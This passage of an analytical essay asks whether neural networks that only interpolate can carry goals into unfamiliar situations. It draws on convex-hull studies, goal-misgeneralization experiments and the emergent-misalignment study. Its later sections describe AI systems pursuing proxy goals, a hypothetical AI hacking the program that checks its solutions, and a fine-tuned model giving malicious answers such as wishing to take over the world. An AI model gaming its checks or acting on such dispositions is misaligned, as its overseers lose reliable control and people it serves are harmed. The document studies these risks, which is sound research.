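| MNIST, trained | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| MNIST, untrained | 94% | 21% | 0% |

An image that is outside the hull on 30 of the 512 numbers must also be outside it on all 512 taken together, for the same reason that an image is outside if its central patch is. So about 99% or more of the ImageNet test images are outside the hull in the full representation.

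The comparison with the untrained network is even stronger evidence against the idea that networks learn to bring new inputs inside the hull. A network with random parameters can't recognize anything, but on ImageNet and CIFAR it puts about as many test images inside the hull as the trained network does, so training made the images recognizable without moving more of them into the hull. On MNIST the trained network puts more images inside, although the estimates for 20 numbers are rough, with margins of 10 and 17 percentage points.

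Yousefzadeh tested whole layers instead of selected numbers. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, he examined a late layer with 4,096 numbers and the next layer, which has 64. Every test image was outside the hull in both. He considered whether the network had learned a low-dimensional manifold on which test images fall inside the hull, and reported "no trace of such manifold".

Measuring distance from the hull in a learned representation still has an advantage over measuring it in pixels. Yousefzadeh and Mollick note that the test images farthest from the hull in pixel space are mostly very white or very black. They suggest that images far from it in the learned representation may actually lack similar training examples.

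Premise 1 fails again if "among the representations of training inputs" means inside the convex hull of those representations in a whole layer. But that reading doesn't quite match Chollet's claim, because the learned manifold may be curved within the layer, just as the data manifold is curved in pixel space.

### How a curved code hides a simple line

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that the hull tests used the wrong coordinates. He illustrates this with two neurons that respond to a position x on a line. Each neuron responds most strongly at one position, and its response falls off on either side in a bell-shaped curve. If the training inputs are two positions on the line, their hull contains every position between them.

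Now suppose we see only the two responses, e^(−x²) and e^(−(x−1)²), and the training inputs are at x = 0 and x = 1. The training inputs become the pairs (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1), and the halfway position, x = 0.5, becomes (0.78, 0.78). The average of the two training pairs is (0.68, 0.68), so the encoded halfway position is not on the straight line between them. Neither is any other position between 0 and 1, because the two responses add up to 1.37 at both ends and to more than that everywhere in between. All the new inputs are now outside the hull, although the neurons still encode only a position on a line.

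To look for such hidden coordinates in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 numbers in its last hidden layer. He then trained an autoencoder on those numbers. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, which here had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. He fed the reproduced values back into the original network, left the rest unchanged, and measured its accuracy on the test images. If accuracy held up, the narrow layer must have kept the information needed for classification.

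Bonnasse-Gahot first checked the method on artificial data whose intrinsic dimension he knew, and accuracy recovered fully once the middle layer had that many numbers. On the real images, eight numbers, or even four, were enough to match the original accuracy. In these coordinates, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images. The more accurate networks also had lower intrinsic dimensions, so he concludes that better networks interpolate more.

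Bonnasse-Gahot's result does not contradict the earlier tests by Balestriero and colleagues and by Yousefzadeh. Those tests used a layer's original activations, where he agrees that new images mostly lie outside the convex hull of the training data. His own test used the coordinates that the autoencoder extracted from those activations.

However, his low figures may be due more to the task than to the images. His networks sort images into ten classes by computing ten scores from the 128 numbers, and the output depends only on the differences between the scores. Nine numbers are therefore enough to determine the output, however complicated the images are. The autoencoder was trained to reproduce all 128 numbers without using the labels, so it would not necessarily keep the right nine. Still, a layer that only has to separate ten classes can be simple even if the data are complicated. A language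 model has to choose among many thousands of possible next words, and there is no reason to expect four or eight coordinates to be enough.

The same information can be written in many different coordinates, and hull membership depends on which ones we use. For example, the point (0, 0) is the average of (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so it is inside their hull. Adding the square of the first coordinate to the second moves the outer points to (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but leaves (0, 0) in place, so it is now outside their hull. No information is lost, because subtracting the square recovers the original points. An autoencoder finds one usable set of coordinates, and another that preserved the information equally well might put a different share of test images inside the hull.

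### Distance predicts accuracy better than the hull does

With 16 coordinates, only about half the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test whether being inside makes a difference to classification. He measured each test image's distance to the nearest training image. He then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors affect the chance of an outcome, to predict whether the network would classify the image correctly.

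Distance to the nearest training image was the main factor in whether a network classified an image correctly. Being inside the hull also helped in the main MNIST experiment, but not reliably in the others. Networks usually classified images close to a training example correctly even when those images were outside the hull, and were more likely to misclassify images that were inside it but far from every training example. The result held for several measures of distance and for most combinations of network and data. The main exception was a type of network that performed poorly on CIFAR-10 anyway.

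Bonnasse-Gahot therefore abandons the hull as a criterion, although he had used it to argue that networks interpolate. He concludes that closeness to the training data is what matters, as in Chollet's local generalization. Of the evidence so far, this helps the objector most, because it links a network's competence to a measurable relation between new inputs and training data. The link was also stronger in the more accurate networks.

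It is less clear that distance causes the errors. A network's last hidden layer tends to gather the images of each class into a cluster. An ambiguous image, such as a 4 that looks like a 9, may land between two clusters and so be far from the training images in both. Its distance would then result from the network's difficulty in classifying it. One of Bonnasse-Gahot's measures, the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class, makes a correlation between distance and error hard to avoid, since a misclassified image has usually landed nearer to another class. His test images also came from the same population as his training images, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly competence declines in unfamiliar situations.

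### Curved representations in a language model

Stronger evidence for curved representations comes from a language model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the representation in one layer, averaged it over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days of the week lay in order around a loop. The months also formed a loop, while letters and people's ages formed open curves.

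They then tested whether the model's answers depend on this shape. They replaced the model's representation with a series of values leading from one day to another, such as Tuesday to Friday, and let the model complete its computation from each. When the values followed the fitted curve, the model's favoured answer moved through the days in order. When they followed the straight line between the two endpoints, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In the middle of some straight paths across the four tasks, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single sensible answer. By one measure, outputs along straight paths strayed about 2.8 times further from the model's natural outputs on average than those along curved paths.

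Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting with an orderly sequence of outputs and searching for representations that would produce it. The paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than the straight line, though the match was looser for the age task than for the other three.

Every point on a straight line between two representations is inside their hull, so the experiment put the model into states that count as interpolation by the hull criterion. The model's outputs nevertheless became less natural, which supports Chollet's preference for curved paths. The experiment also justifies a choice of coordinates better than Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder does, because moving along the curve changes the model's answers in an orderly way.

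But the experiment doesn't show that new inputs land on such curves, since Wurgaft and colleagues set the intermediate states themselves. Averaging over questions with the same answer also hides any differences between those questions. And each curve traces a single concept whose order the experimenters already knew. A loop of weekdays has one intrinsic dimension, but we can't infer from this how many coordinates the model needs to represent an ordinary page of text.

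Another experiment complicates the idea that training fixes the manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the 25 positions of a five-by-five grid and gave a language model a long list of the words visited on a random walk around it. The model's representations of the words formed the shape of the grid. Distances along a surface fitted to these representations had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the model's outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. The words were probably familiar from training, but their arrangement came from the prompt. An objector could reply that the model had learned from its training texts how to pick up such arrangements. That may well be true, but the model would then be interpolating among ways of picking up arrangements, and it is hard to say what space those lie in.

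Closeness in a representation can also differ from closeness in the world. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. The car's positions formed a closed curve in the network's representation, so the wall at one end of the track and the goal at the other were neighbours, even though the car has to cross the whole valley to get from one to the other. The researchers attribute this to the two places looking distinctive.

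### Adding on a clock

The weekday questions are a form of modular addition, in which numbers start again after a fixed total, like the hours on a clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network that learned modular addition by turning numbers into rotations around circles. A simplified version, with one circle and twelve hours, shows how an unseen input can be outside the hull in one layer and coincide with a training example in the next.

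Suppose training never included the pair 9 + 7. The correct answer is 4, because seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. In one-hot encoding, this pair is outside the convex hull of the training pairs, as is every unseen pair.

The network's first step turns each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Nine becomes 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and seven becomes 210 degrees, or (−0.87, −0.5). The pair is now a list of four numbers, but it is still outside the hull. The twelve hours are the corners of a regular twelve-sided figure, and no corner is a weighted average of the others. So a weighted average of training pairs could equal 9 + 7 only if every pair in it had 9 as its first number and 7 as its second, and training included no such pair.

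The next step adds the two angles, using the standard formulas:

- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9 + 7, the result is (−0.5, 0.87), an angle of 120 degrees, or four o'clock. The pairs 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 give the same two numbers. If either was in the training set, the unseen pair is now at distance zero from a training example. This would happen for nearly every unseen pair if training used a random 30% of the 144 possible pairs. Each answer comes from 12 pairs, so the chance that training included none of the other 11 is about 2%.

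An objector can fairly say that the network interpolates in the layer that holds the sum. But an unseen pair gets the right representation in that layer only because the previous step added its angles correctly, using formulas that work for every pair, trained or not. If we call the whole process interpolation because of that last layer, we leave out the addition that made the network generalize.

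The clock formulas that fit the training pairs also determine the network's answers to the other pairs, so a network's outputs away from its training examples need not be arbitrary by-products of fitting. This is a favourable case, since the task follows an exact rule and the network has learned it. A network that had memorized the training pairs would have no such formulas to apply to 9 + 7.

### How weak the criterion can become

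Interpolation in representation space can also be so easy to achieve that we learn nothing about the network from it. The clearest case is a representation with a single number. Suppose the training set gives N values of that number, and a new value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The new value is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ordering of all the values. It falls outside the training range only if it comes first or last, so it falls inside with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1).

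With ten training values, a new value already has an 82% chance of falling inside their range. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the chance is 99.996%, so we would expect about one of the 10,000 test images at most to fall outside the range on any single feature. This holds even for a feature that is neither useful nor learned, such as a random weighted sum of pixels fixed before anyone looks at the data. So if a representation has only one dimension, a high share of test images inside the hull is no evidence that the network has learned anything.

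That calculation assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution. But many networks contain squashing functions, which confine a feature to a fixed range whatever the input is. For example, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. If the training inputs produced values from 0.001 to 0.999, any input with z between about −6.9 and 6.9 produces a value in that range. Even z = 1,000,000 produces a value less than 0.001 above it. So an input could be nothing like the training inputs and still be within the training range on this feature, or very close to it.

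The outputs of an image classifier have the same property. A network with ten classes typically ends in ten probabilities that add up to one. If each class gets a probability close to one on some training image, the hull of the training outputs contains nearly every possible output. The network then interpolates at this final layer on practically any input, including random noise. Yousefzadeh and Mollick mention a network that classifies an X-ray of a liver as a truck with 100% confidence. Its output for the X-ray would be indistinguishable from its output for a clear photograph of a truck.

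A new input's representation can therefore land among familiar ones whether the network succeeds or fails. On the clock, 9 + 7 ends up with 1 + 3 because the two sums have the same answer, but the liver ends up with the trucks because the network has lost the differences that matter. To tell these cases apart, we need to know the network's task and which differences between inputs are relevant to it, and we can't learn that from the geometry alone.

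### The objector has to choose a space

The same input can be outside the hull of the training examples in one layer and inside it in the next. It can also be outside the hull in a layer's activations but inside it in coordinates extracted from them. An objector who claims that networks only interpolate in representation space therefore has to specify which space they mean, and has to do so before testing the claim. Otherwise, someone who wants to call a success interpolation can keep searching until they find a layer, or a small set of coordinates, in which the input is inside the hull.

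The least arbitrary choice is to use all of a layer's activations unchanged, because this requires no further analysis. But premise 1 is then false for the image networks that Balestriero and colleagues and Yousefzadeh tested. Another natural choice, and roughly what Bonnasse-Gahot looked for, is the smallest set of coordinates that preserves the network's outputs. This makes premise 1 plausible, but the outputs always preserve themselves. Unless something else limits the search, it can therefore end at the final layer, where even noise is interpolated.

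The objector's best choice is probably a version of Chollet's manifold supported by experiments like those of Wurgaft and colleagues. The objector would identify a surface in the network's representations, show by intervening that the network's behaviour follows it, and check whether new inputs land on the part that the training examples cover. This would be a real test because a new input could fail it. So far, researchers have mapped such surfaces for simple concepts like weekdays and positions on a grid, but nobody has mapped the space in which Jeremy Howard's C compiler would lie between Rust programs and other compilers.

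But suppose the objector could do this, and new inputs almost always lay on the surface among the training examples. Premise 1 would then be true in an interesting sense, but it would be true because the network represents many different inputs in the same way, as the clock network does with 9 + 7 and 1 + 3. Premise 2 would then require that no situation unlike training could be one of those inputs, at least where goal pursuit is concerned.

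## Can a goal carry over to new inputs by interpolation?

The compatibility argument is that a network could interpolate in representation space and pursue a goal out of distribution at the same time, which would make premise 2 false. If a network gives an unfamiliar situation the same representation as a familiar one, it will do the same thing in both. This can be a serious mistake, as when a network classifies an X-ray of a liver as a truck. But if the two situations are alike in the way that matters for some goal, doing the same thing in both is a way of pursuing that goal.

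### A policy in two steps

We can think of any policy as two steps. A representation step φ turns the input x into a list of numbers φ(x), and a decision step d turns those numbers into the action d(φ(x)).

Suppose an agent has learned to walk to a flag in a stone courtyard. Its representation step converts each camera image into one number, the direction of the flag in degrees. Its decision step turns the agent by that angle and moves it one pace forward. In training, the flag appeared in every direction. Now we put the agent in a forest, where the camera images are unlike any in training and lie outside the convex hull of the training images. If the representation step still locates the flag, say 40 degrees to the right, the decision step receives a number it often received in training. The agent turns 40 degrees, takes a pace, and repeats the process with each new image until it reaches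 the flag.

At every pace, the new representation lies among those of the training inputs, so the network only interpolates. The agent still steers competently towards an outcome in a situation unlike its training, contrary to premise 2.

The example also bears on the objector's explanation of failure, which is that the by-products of fitting are very unlikely to supply a long series of well-chosen actions. The forest agent's actions are not by-products, because its decision step had ample training on every direction. A long walk is no harder than a short one as long as the agent keeps locating the flag. An occasional error does little damage, because the agent can use the next image to correct its course.

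### The coin and the post

The forest agent has only one thing to walk to. A second example shows what happens when training leaves two candidates. An agent stands on a straight track with a coin and a red post. It measures each object's offset from itself, counting places to the right as positive and places to the left as negative. In training, the coin always stands beside the post, so the two offsets are the same number, anywhere from −10 to 10. The trainers reward the agent for reaching the coin. The agent computes a score:

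score = a × coin + (1 − a) × post

Here a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The agent moves right if the score is positive and left if it is negative, and keeps going until it reaches an object.

When both offsets equal s, the score is a × s + (1 − a) × s, which is s for every a. So every value of a produces perfect behaviour in training, and no amount of extra data of the same kind could distinguish them.

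At test, the coin is at −3 and the post is at 5. The score is now −3a + 5(1 − a), or 5 − 8a, which is zero when a is 0.625.

| Value of a | Score at test | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | To the post |
| 0.5 | 1 | To the post |
| 0.625 | 0 | Nowhere |
| 0.7 | −0.6 | To the coin |
| 1 | −3 | To the coin |

Whether the agent interpolates depends on what its representation keeps. A network that keeps only the coin's offset receives −3, which is well inside its training range, and sends the agent to the coin. A network that keeps only the post's offset receives 5, also well inside its training range, and sends the agent to the post. Both networks interpolate and are competent, but they send the agent in opposite directions. The second is a case of goal misgeneralization, since the trainers wanted the agent to go to the coin.

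A network that keeps both offsets receives the pair (−3, 5). The two numbers are equal in every training pair, so the convex hull of the training pairs is the line segment from (−10, −10) to (10, 10). The new pair is about 5.7 units from that segment, so this network has to extrapolate.

Extrapolation does no harm as long as the score is a weighted average, because the agent still walks to one object or the other. But other formulas fit the training data equally well. One is coin + (coin − post)², where the squared term is zero whenever the objects are together. With the coin at −8 and the post at −3, this score is −8 + 25 = 17, and the agent walks right, away from both. The objector has this kind of by-product in mind. *Engression* (2023), a paper proposing a new regression method, also contrasts linear models, which can extrapolate but are inflexible, with neural networks and other nonlinear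 models, which have deficiencies in extrapolation.

Even the weighted average can fail if the agent recomputes its score after every step, because the agent then stops where the score reaches zero, at position 5 − 8a. For a = 0.5 that is position 1, between the two objects. The agent reaches an object only if a = 0 or a = 1. The compatibility argument is therefore strongest when a network has discarded every feature except the one it follows, and weaker when it has kept several features that always agreed in training.

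### What the argument needs

For a goal to carry over in this way, the representation step has to represent new inputs correctly. It must output 40 degrees when the flag is at 40 degrees, but not when only a red leaf is there. The decision step has to depend on the abstract feature, such as the flag's direction, rather than on something that happened to accompany it. The agent's skills must also work in the new situation. An agent that has only learned to walk on stone may represent the flag's direction correctly and still fall over on ice.

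Ngo and colleagues point out that a policy that plans would be less likely to act incompetently if it had a better model of what its actions lead to. But if the part that scores outcomes is biased, a better model doesn't correct the bias, and it makes the policy more effective at pursuing the wrong outcome.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that real policies can have such a two-step structure. It examines a network that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right during training, but could be anywhere during testing. In the tests, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

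About halfway through the network, a layer produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose high values marked the location of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze, then checked the network's preferred move at the point where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there.

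So the network has something like a representation of where the cheese is, and its later layers use it to decide where to go. But the experiment doesn't fit the compatibility argument perfectly. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing the channels did, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. Since the cheese was never outside the top-right area in training, high values at other positions in those channels were presumably rare or absent. If so, the network was extrapolating in that layer when it tracked cheese at the bottom left. The experiment therefore supports the split into representation and decision better than it supports the claim that the network only interpolates.

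Researchers can also test whether a policy keeps its skills when it pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes levels where the intended goal and a proxy call for different behaviour from levels where they call for the same behaviour. A low score on the first kind of level could mean that the policy was pursuing the proxy or that it was no longer acting competently. To find out which, the researchers scored the same behaviour by the proxy goal, which they had never used in training. Proxy scores were high where true scores were low, which suggests that the policies kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

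The compatibility argument refutes the claim that a network that only interpolates cannot pursue a goal in a situation unlike training, but it doesn't show how often its conditions hold. The objection also succeeds if interpolation almost always rules out goal pursuit, and a single coherent example doesn't show otherwise. One reason to expect aims to carry over, given by Ngo and colleagues, is that an aim with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", so a training process that favours simple solutions may produce the broader aim. The same preference could also favour a crude feature over the one the trainers intended.

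### Why training can leave the aim open

In the coin-and-post example, something other than the training data has to determine a, and this might be the network's starting weights. Suppose the network learns its two weights separately, starting from random values, and is trained to output the offset that the coin and the post share. Because the two inputs are always equal in training, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum moves towards 1, but the difference between them stays at its starting value.

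If the weights for coin and post start at 0.3 and 0, they end at 0.65 and 0.35, and the agent goes to the coin at test. If they start at 0.2 and 0, they end at 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent goes to the post. A small chance difference in the starting weights decides which goal the agent pursues, and the trainers see no difference in its behavior until the coin and post are separated.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports something very similar in practice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simple maze game. Within each experiment, the runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. In one experiment, the agents learned to reach a yellow line on a black background. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent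 could find the line equally well in training through either the red channel or the green one.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered the trained agents a red line and a green line, the agents were split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. The agents that preferred green stayed competent, while those that preferred red lost some of their skill. The colour channel an agent relied on also explained much of an apparent preference for colour over shape. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so when offered a yellow gem and a red line, it goes to the gem. The agents' preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line.

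Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A test of a few dozen agents would probably have missed it.

According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the general pattern requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not elsewhere. Whether the network learns the proxy then depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. A proxy is often easier to learn than the intended objective. For example, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food and love.

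More capable systems would have more ways to behave identically in training for different reasons. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, imagine an AI that learns to solve puzzles and could cheat by hacking the program that checks its solutions. If the trainers penalize hacking, the AI may become averse to hacking itself, or it may acquire the false belief that hacking doesn't work. In the second case, it would behave well until it discovered its mistake. This is a thought experiment, but it shows that an aim can be ambiguous even when the trainers have penalized the behaviour they worry about.

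### Can data pin the aim down?

An optimist can reply that training data often determine much more than these examples suggest. Zack M. Davis gives both sides in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an online dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia's main example is modular addition, where a network trained on some of the sums learns a method that also gives the right answers to the others. A pessimist could have argued beforehand that this was hopeless, because far more functions fit the training sums and fail on the rest than get every sum right. Simplicia therefore thinks it is not enough to argue that few of the many possible goals are good.

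This is a strong argument against simply counting possibilities. A reader's comment under another post, *Deep Learning Is Function Approximation*, explains that the counting has to be replaced by a notion of which functions are simple, because without one, statistical learning theory makes no prediction about a network's behaviour on new examples. One would also have to show that gradient descent tends to find the simple functions.

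Doomimir replies that messier tasks have no unique solution. Simplicia answers with the example of word2vec and FastText, two systems that represent words as lists of numbers. The systems use different code, learned from different data, and produce lists that look completely different. But if we describe each word by how similar it is to a shared set of reference words, the two systems' representations are extremely similar. Language itself seems to determine a good deal of how these systems represent it.

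However, both examples concern what a network represents or computes, rather than which of two matching features it acts on. Two networks could represent the positions of the coin and the post identically and still have different values of a. Modular addition also has an obvious simplest rule, whereas "go to the coin" and "go to the post" are equally simple. As Doomimir says, "The goals you wanted aren't a property of the training data itself." Nothing in the coin-and-post data marks the coin as the object the trainers had in mind.

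Simplicia's most practical answer is to vary the training. She mentions a video-game agent that headed for the right-hand edge of each level instead of the coin, which had always been there in training. She says that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes is enough to prevent this. The arithmetic in our example supports her answer. Suppose the trainers add one case with the coin at −3 and the post at 5, and reward the agent for going left. Then only values of a above 0.625 fit the data. Adding another case, with the coin at −1 and the post at 9, raises this lower bound to 0.9.

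But trainers can only separate the coin from the post if they have thought of the post. They might not think to move a lamp above the coin, for example. Doomimir asks whether Simplicia could have named the video-game failure in advance, and says this would be necessary with sufficiently powerful systems.

A comment under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* cites a subtler pair of aims from a 2015 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A system that labels videos might learn what an apple looks like, or it might learn to predict what a human would label as an apple. Both aims produce the same labels on ordinary videos, so more footage of fruit wouldn't show which one the system had learned. They can differ on a video that shows no apple, only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple.

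Doomimir compares a language model to an actress who plays a drunk without being drunk, since in both cases outward appearance doesn't reveal the aim. A commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, an earlier dialogue in the series, objects that this kind of comparison assumes a hidden agent inside the model with goals of its own. The coin-and-post example doesn't need that assumption. An agent that goes to the post follows a rule that happened to produce the same behaviour in training as seeking the coin, so it doesn't have to be pretending to want the coin.

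Evidence from outside machine learning doesn't settle the dispute either. In *The Standard Analogy*, the next dialogue, Doomimir appeals to human evolution, which selected only for genetic fitness but produced humans with other aims. But evolution is very different from gradient descent, and we can't infer from one case how often training does the same.

Simplicia expects the intended behaviour to carry over to new situations, and Doomimir expects some other behaviour to carry over. Neither expects networks to become harmlessly incompetent there, so it hardly matters to the interpolation objection which of them is right. An objector who borrows Doomimir's point that training leaves open which function the network learns would still have to show that most of the possible functions are incompetent in new situations.

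### Three replies from the objector

One reply is that only a shallow cue carries over. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on black backgrounds mostly reacted to a colour channel, and few if any needed a concept of a line. That is probably right, but such an agent can still find its way through a maze to whatever appears in that channel. A shallow cue gives the agent a different aim from the intended one but leaves it competent.

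The reply is stronger as a claim about the range of inputs on which a goal carries over. Some of the agents lost skill in a test with a blue line, and one did worse than a random agent when both lines appeared in only a single channel. Goal pursuit that relies on a shallow cue can persist on new inputs that contain the cue, but it tends to break down when the cue is missing. To save premise 2, the objector would need to show that networks learn almost only shallow cues and that these cues are almost always missing in the situations people worry about. The InstructGPT result, in which a model fine-tuned on English instructions also followed French ones, suggests that at least some learned features are more abstract than shallow cues.

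The objector may also say that the network's representation can't capture a truly new situation. This is a better reply, because some situations require distinctions that the network never learned to make. If the forest agent comes to a glass door, knowing the direction of the flag won't help, and the agent will walk into the glass. But not everything new matters to the goal. The agent can rightly ignore moss and birdsong, because it doesn't need to represent them to reach the flag.

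The objector therefore has to say which new situations lack a place before seeing whether the network handles them. If "truly new" just means whatever the network fails to handle, the reply is true by definition and predicts nothing. If it means situations that call for new distinctions, premise 2 is plausible for them, but premise 1 becomes a bold claim about what networks can learn.

Barnett and Gillen warn about AI that can carry out large scientific projects, which involve novel and diverse obstacles. They argue that such an AI must recognize good outcomes in regions it has never explored, and that its trainers have little control over how its goal applies there. An objector who thinks that networks cannot handle such novelty should conclude that networks will never do this kind of science. The warning would then not apply, but only because the AI it describes would never exist. That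 forecast about capabilities would need its own evidence.

The last reply is that following a feature doesn't count as pursuing a goal. There are stricter notions. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself performs optimization, and "mesa-objective" for what it optimizes. The coin-and-post agent is barely more sophisticated than a thermostat. It doesn't qualify as a mesa-optimizer because it compares no alternatives and predicts nothing.

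The maze network is a harder case, because it finds its way around walls to a place that differs from maze to maze. Its aim also varies with the situation. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether it would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One could say that it has two goals and its surroundings determine which it pursues, or that it has no goal. Either way, it often navigates competently to a place its trainers didn't intend.

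Premise 2 still fails under the stricter notion, because the compatibility argument also works for planners. In PlaNet, the planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, each learned part could receive only representations that lie among those it was trained on, while the agent as a whole plans in a place it has never been. Every learned part would interpolate, but the agent would still choose its actions by predicting which of them lead to a favoured outcome.

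Planning makes it harder to stay within the trained region. Doomimir warns that a learned function may have strange values near some inputs, and that a powerful system could exploit them. A search that picks the highest-scoring of many plans tends to pick plans whose scores are too high. If a plan scored too high because the agent mispredicted what its actions would lead to, it will probably fail, as the objector would expect. But if the agent overrated the outcome itself, it may carry out the plan perfectly and achieve something nobody wanted.

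## What have experiments found about aims carrying over from training?

The compatibility argument is that a network could carry an aim into new situations while only interpolating among its representations. Experiments can test whether real networks do this. Early experiments moved game-playing agents into altered levels and recorded where they went. Since 2025, researchers have mostly fine-tuned language models on a narrow task and then tested them on something unrelated.

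### Game-playing agents

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One involved the video-game agent from Davis's dialogue, which trained on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach it. A program generates the levels, which vary too much for memorizing a few to help. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the trained agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

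The trained agents weren't completely indifferent to the coin. An agent that can't see the coin will sometimes run into it by chance, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would miss it and reach the end. The trained agents missed it and reached the end less often than that. Simplicia's remedy also worked well. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more reliably in testing, and a larger share of such levels helped more.

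In one of their maze tasks, agents trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner in testing even when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a small area around the corner during training did not eliminate this behavior, and the network that Mini and colleagues examined is another example. In another maze task, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

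Ramanauskas and Şimşek got the same result in smaller mazes without dead ends. They also note that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching the gem is therefore weak evidence of skill, so they measured skill separately from preference.

The CoinRun agents pursued a goal by the behavioural definition, because they steered past varied obstacles to the same kind of place. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent was maximizing some reward than if it was following a rule not optimized for anything. They ran this test in a simple grid world.

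The agent's goal is harder to identify, because an agent that runs to the right might be aiming either to move right or to reach the wall behind the coin. Further tests supported "move right" for the part of the network that chooses actions, but the part that predicts future reward had learned to assign high value to a location rather than to the coin.

The difference between training and testing was small in all these experiments. An object moved or changed colour, while the rest of the level came from the same generator. Langosco and colleagues did not measure where the agents' representations of the test levels lay, but it is natural to guess that they lay among those of the training levels, since a stretch of CoinRun without a coin looks like most of a training level.

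Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a case that the training was not designed to produce. An agent was trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed each round. Its training partner knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent still navigated around the obstacles, but it followed the new partner and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its rewards.

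When Shah and colleagues flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. This gives the objector some support, because the agent had stayed competent when following the wrong partner, which produced scenes much like those in training, but failed when the flip made every scene look different. As with CoinRun, the role of the representation is inferred from behaviour. Shah and colleagues define a goal by what a system does, and don't require the system to represent the goal internally.

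### From insecure code to malicious answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found carry-over to questions much less like the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

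How often models give misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way.

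In another control, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. A habit of writing flawed code therefore can't explain the malicious answers. The model must have learned something from the combination of request and answer, presumably about the kind of assistant that would slip a security flaw into a user's program.

Test questions such as "hey I feel bored" were far from the fine-tuning data, which consisted of requests for Python code, but not from the pretraining data, which contain a lot of ordinary conversation. The experiment still tests Ngo and colleagues' claim, because that claim is about goals that carry over beyond the fine-tuning distribution.

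The experiment shows a disposition but doesn't test goal pursuit. The model gave single replies, overcame no obstacles and brought nothing about, and saying that one would like to rule the world is very different from trying to. The result bears on premise 2 only by showing that something learned in one setting can be abstract enough to govern behaviour in a very different one.

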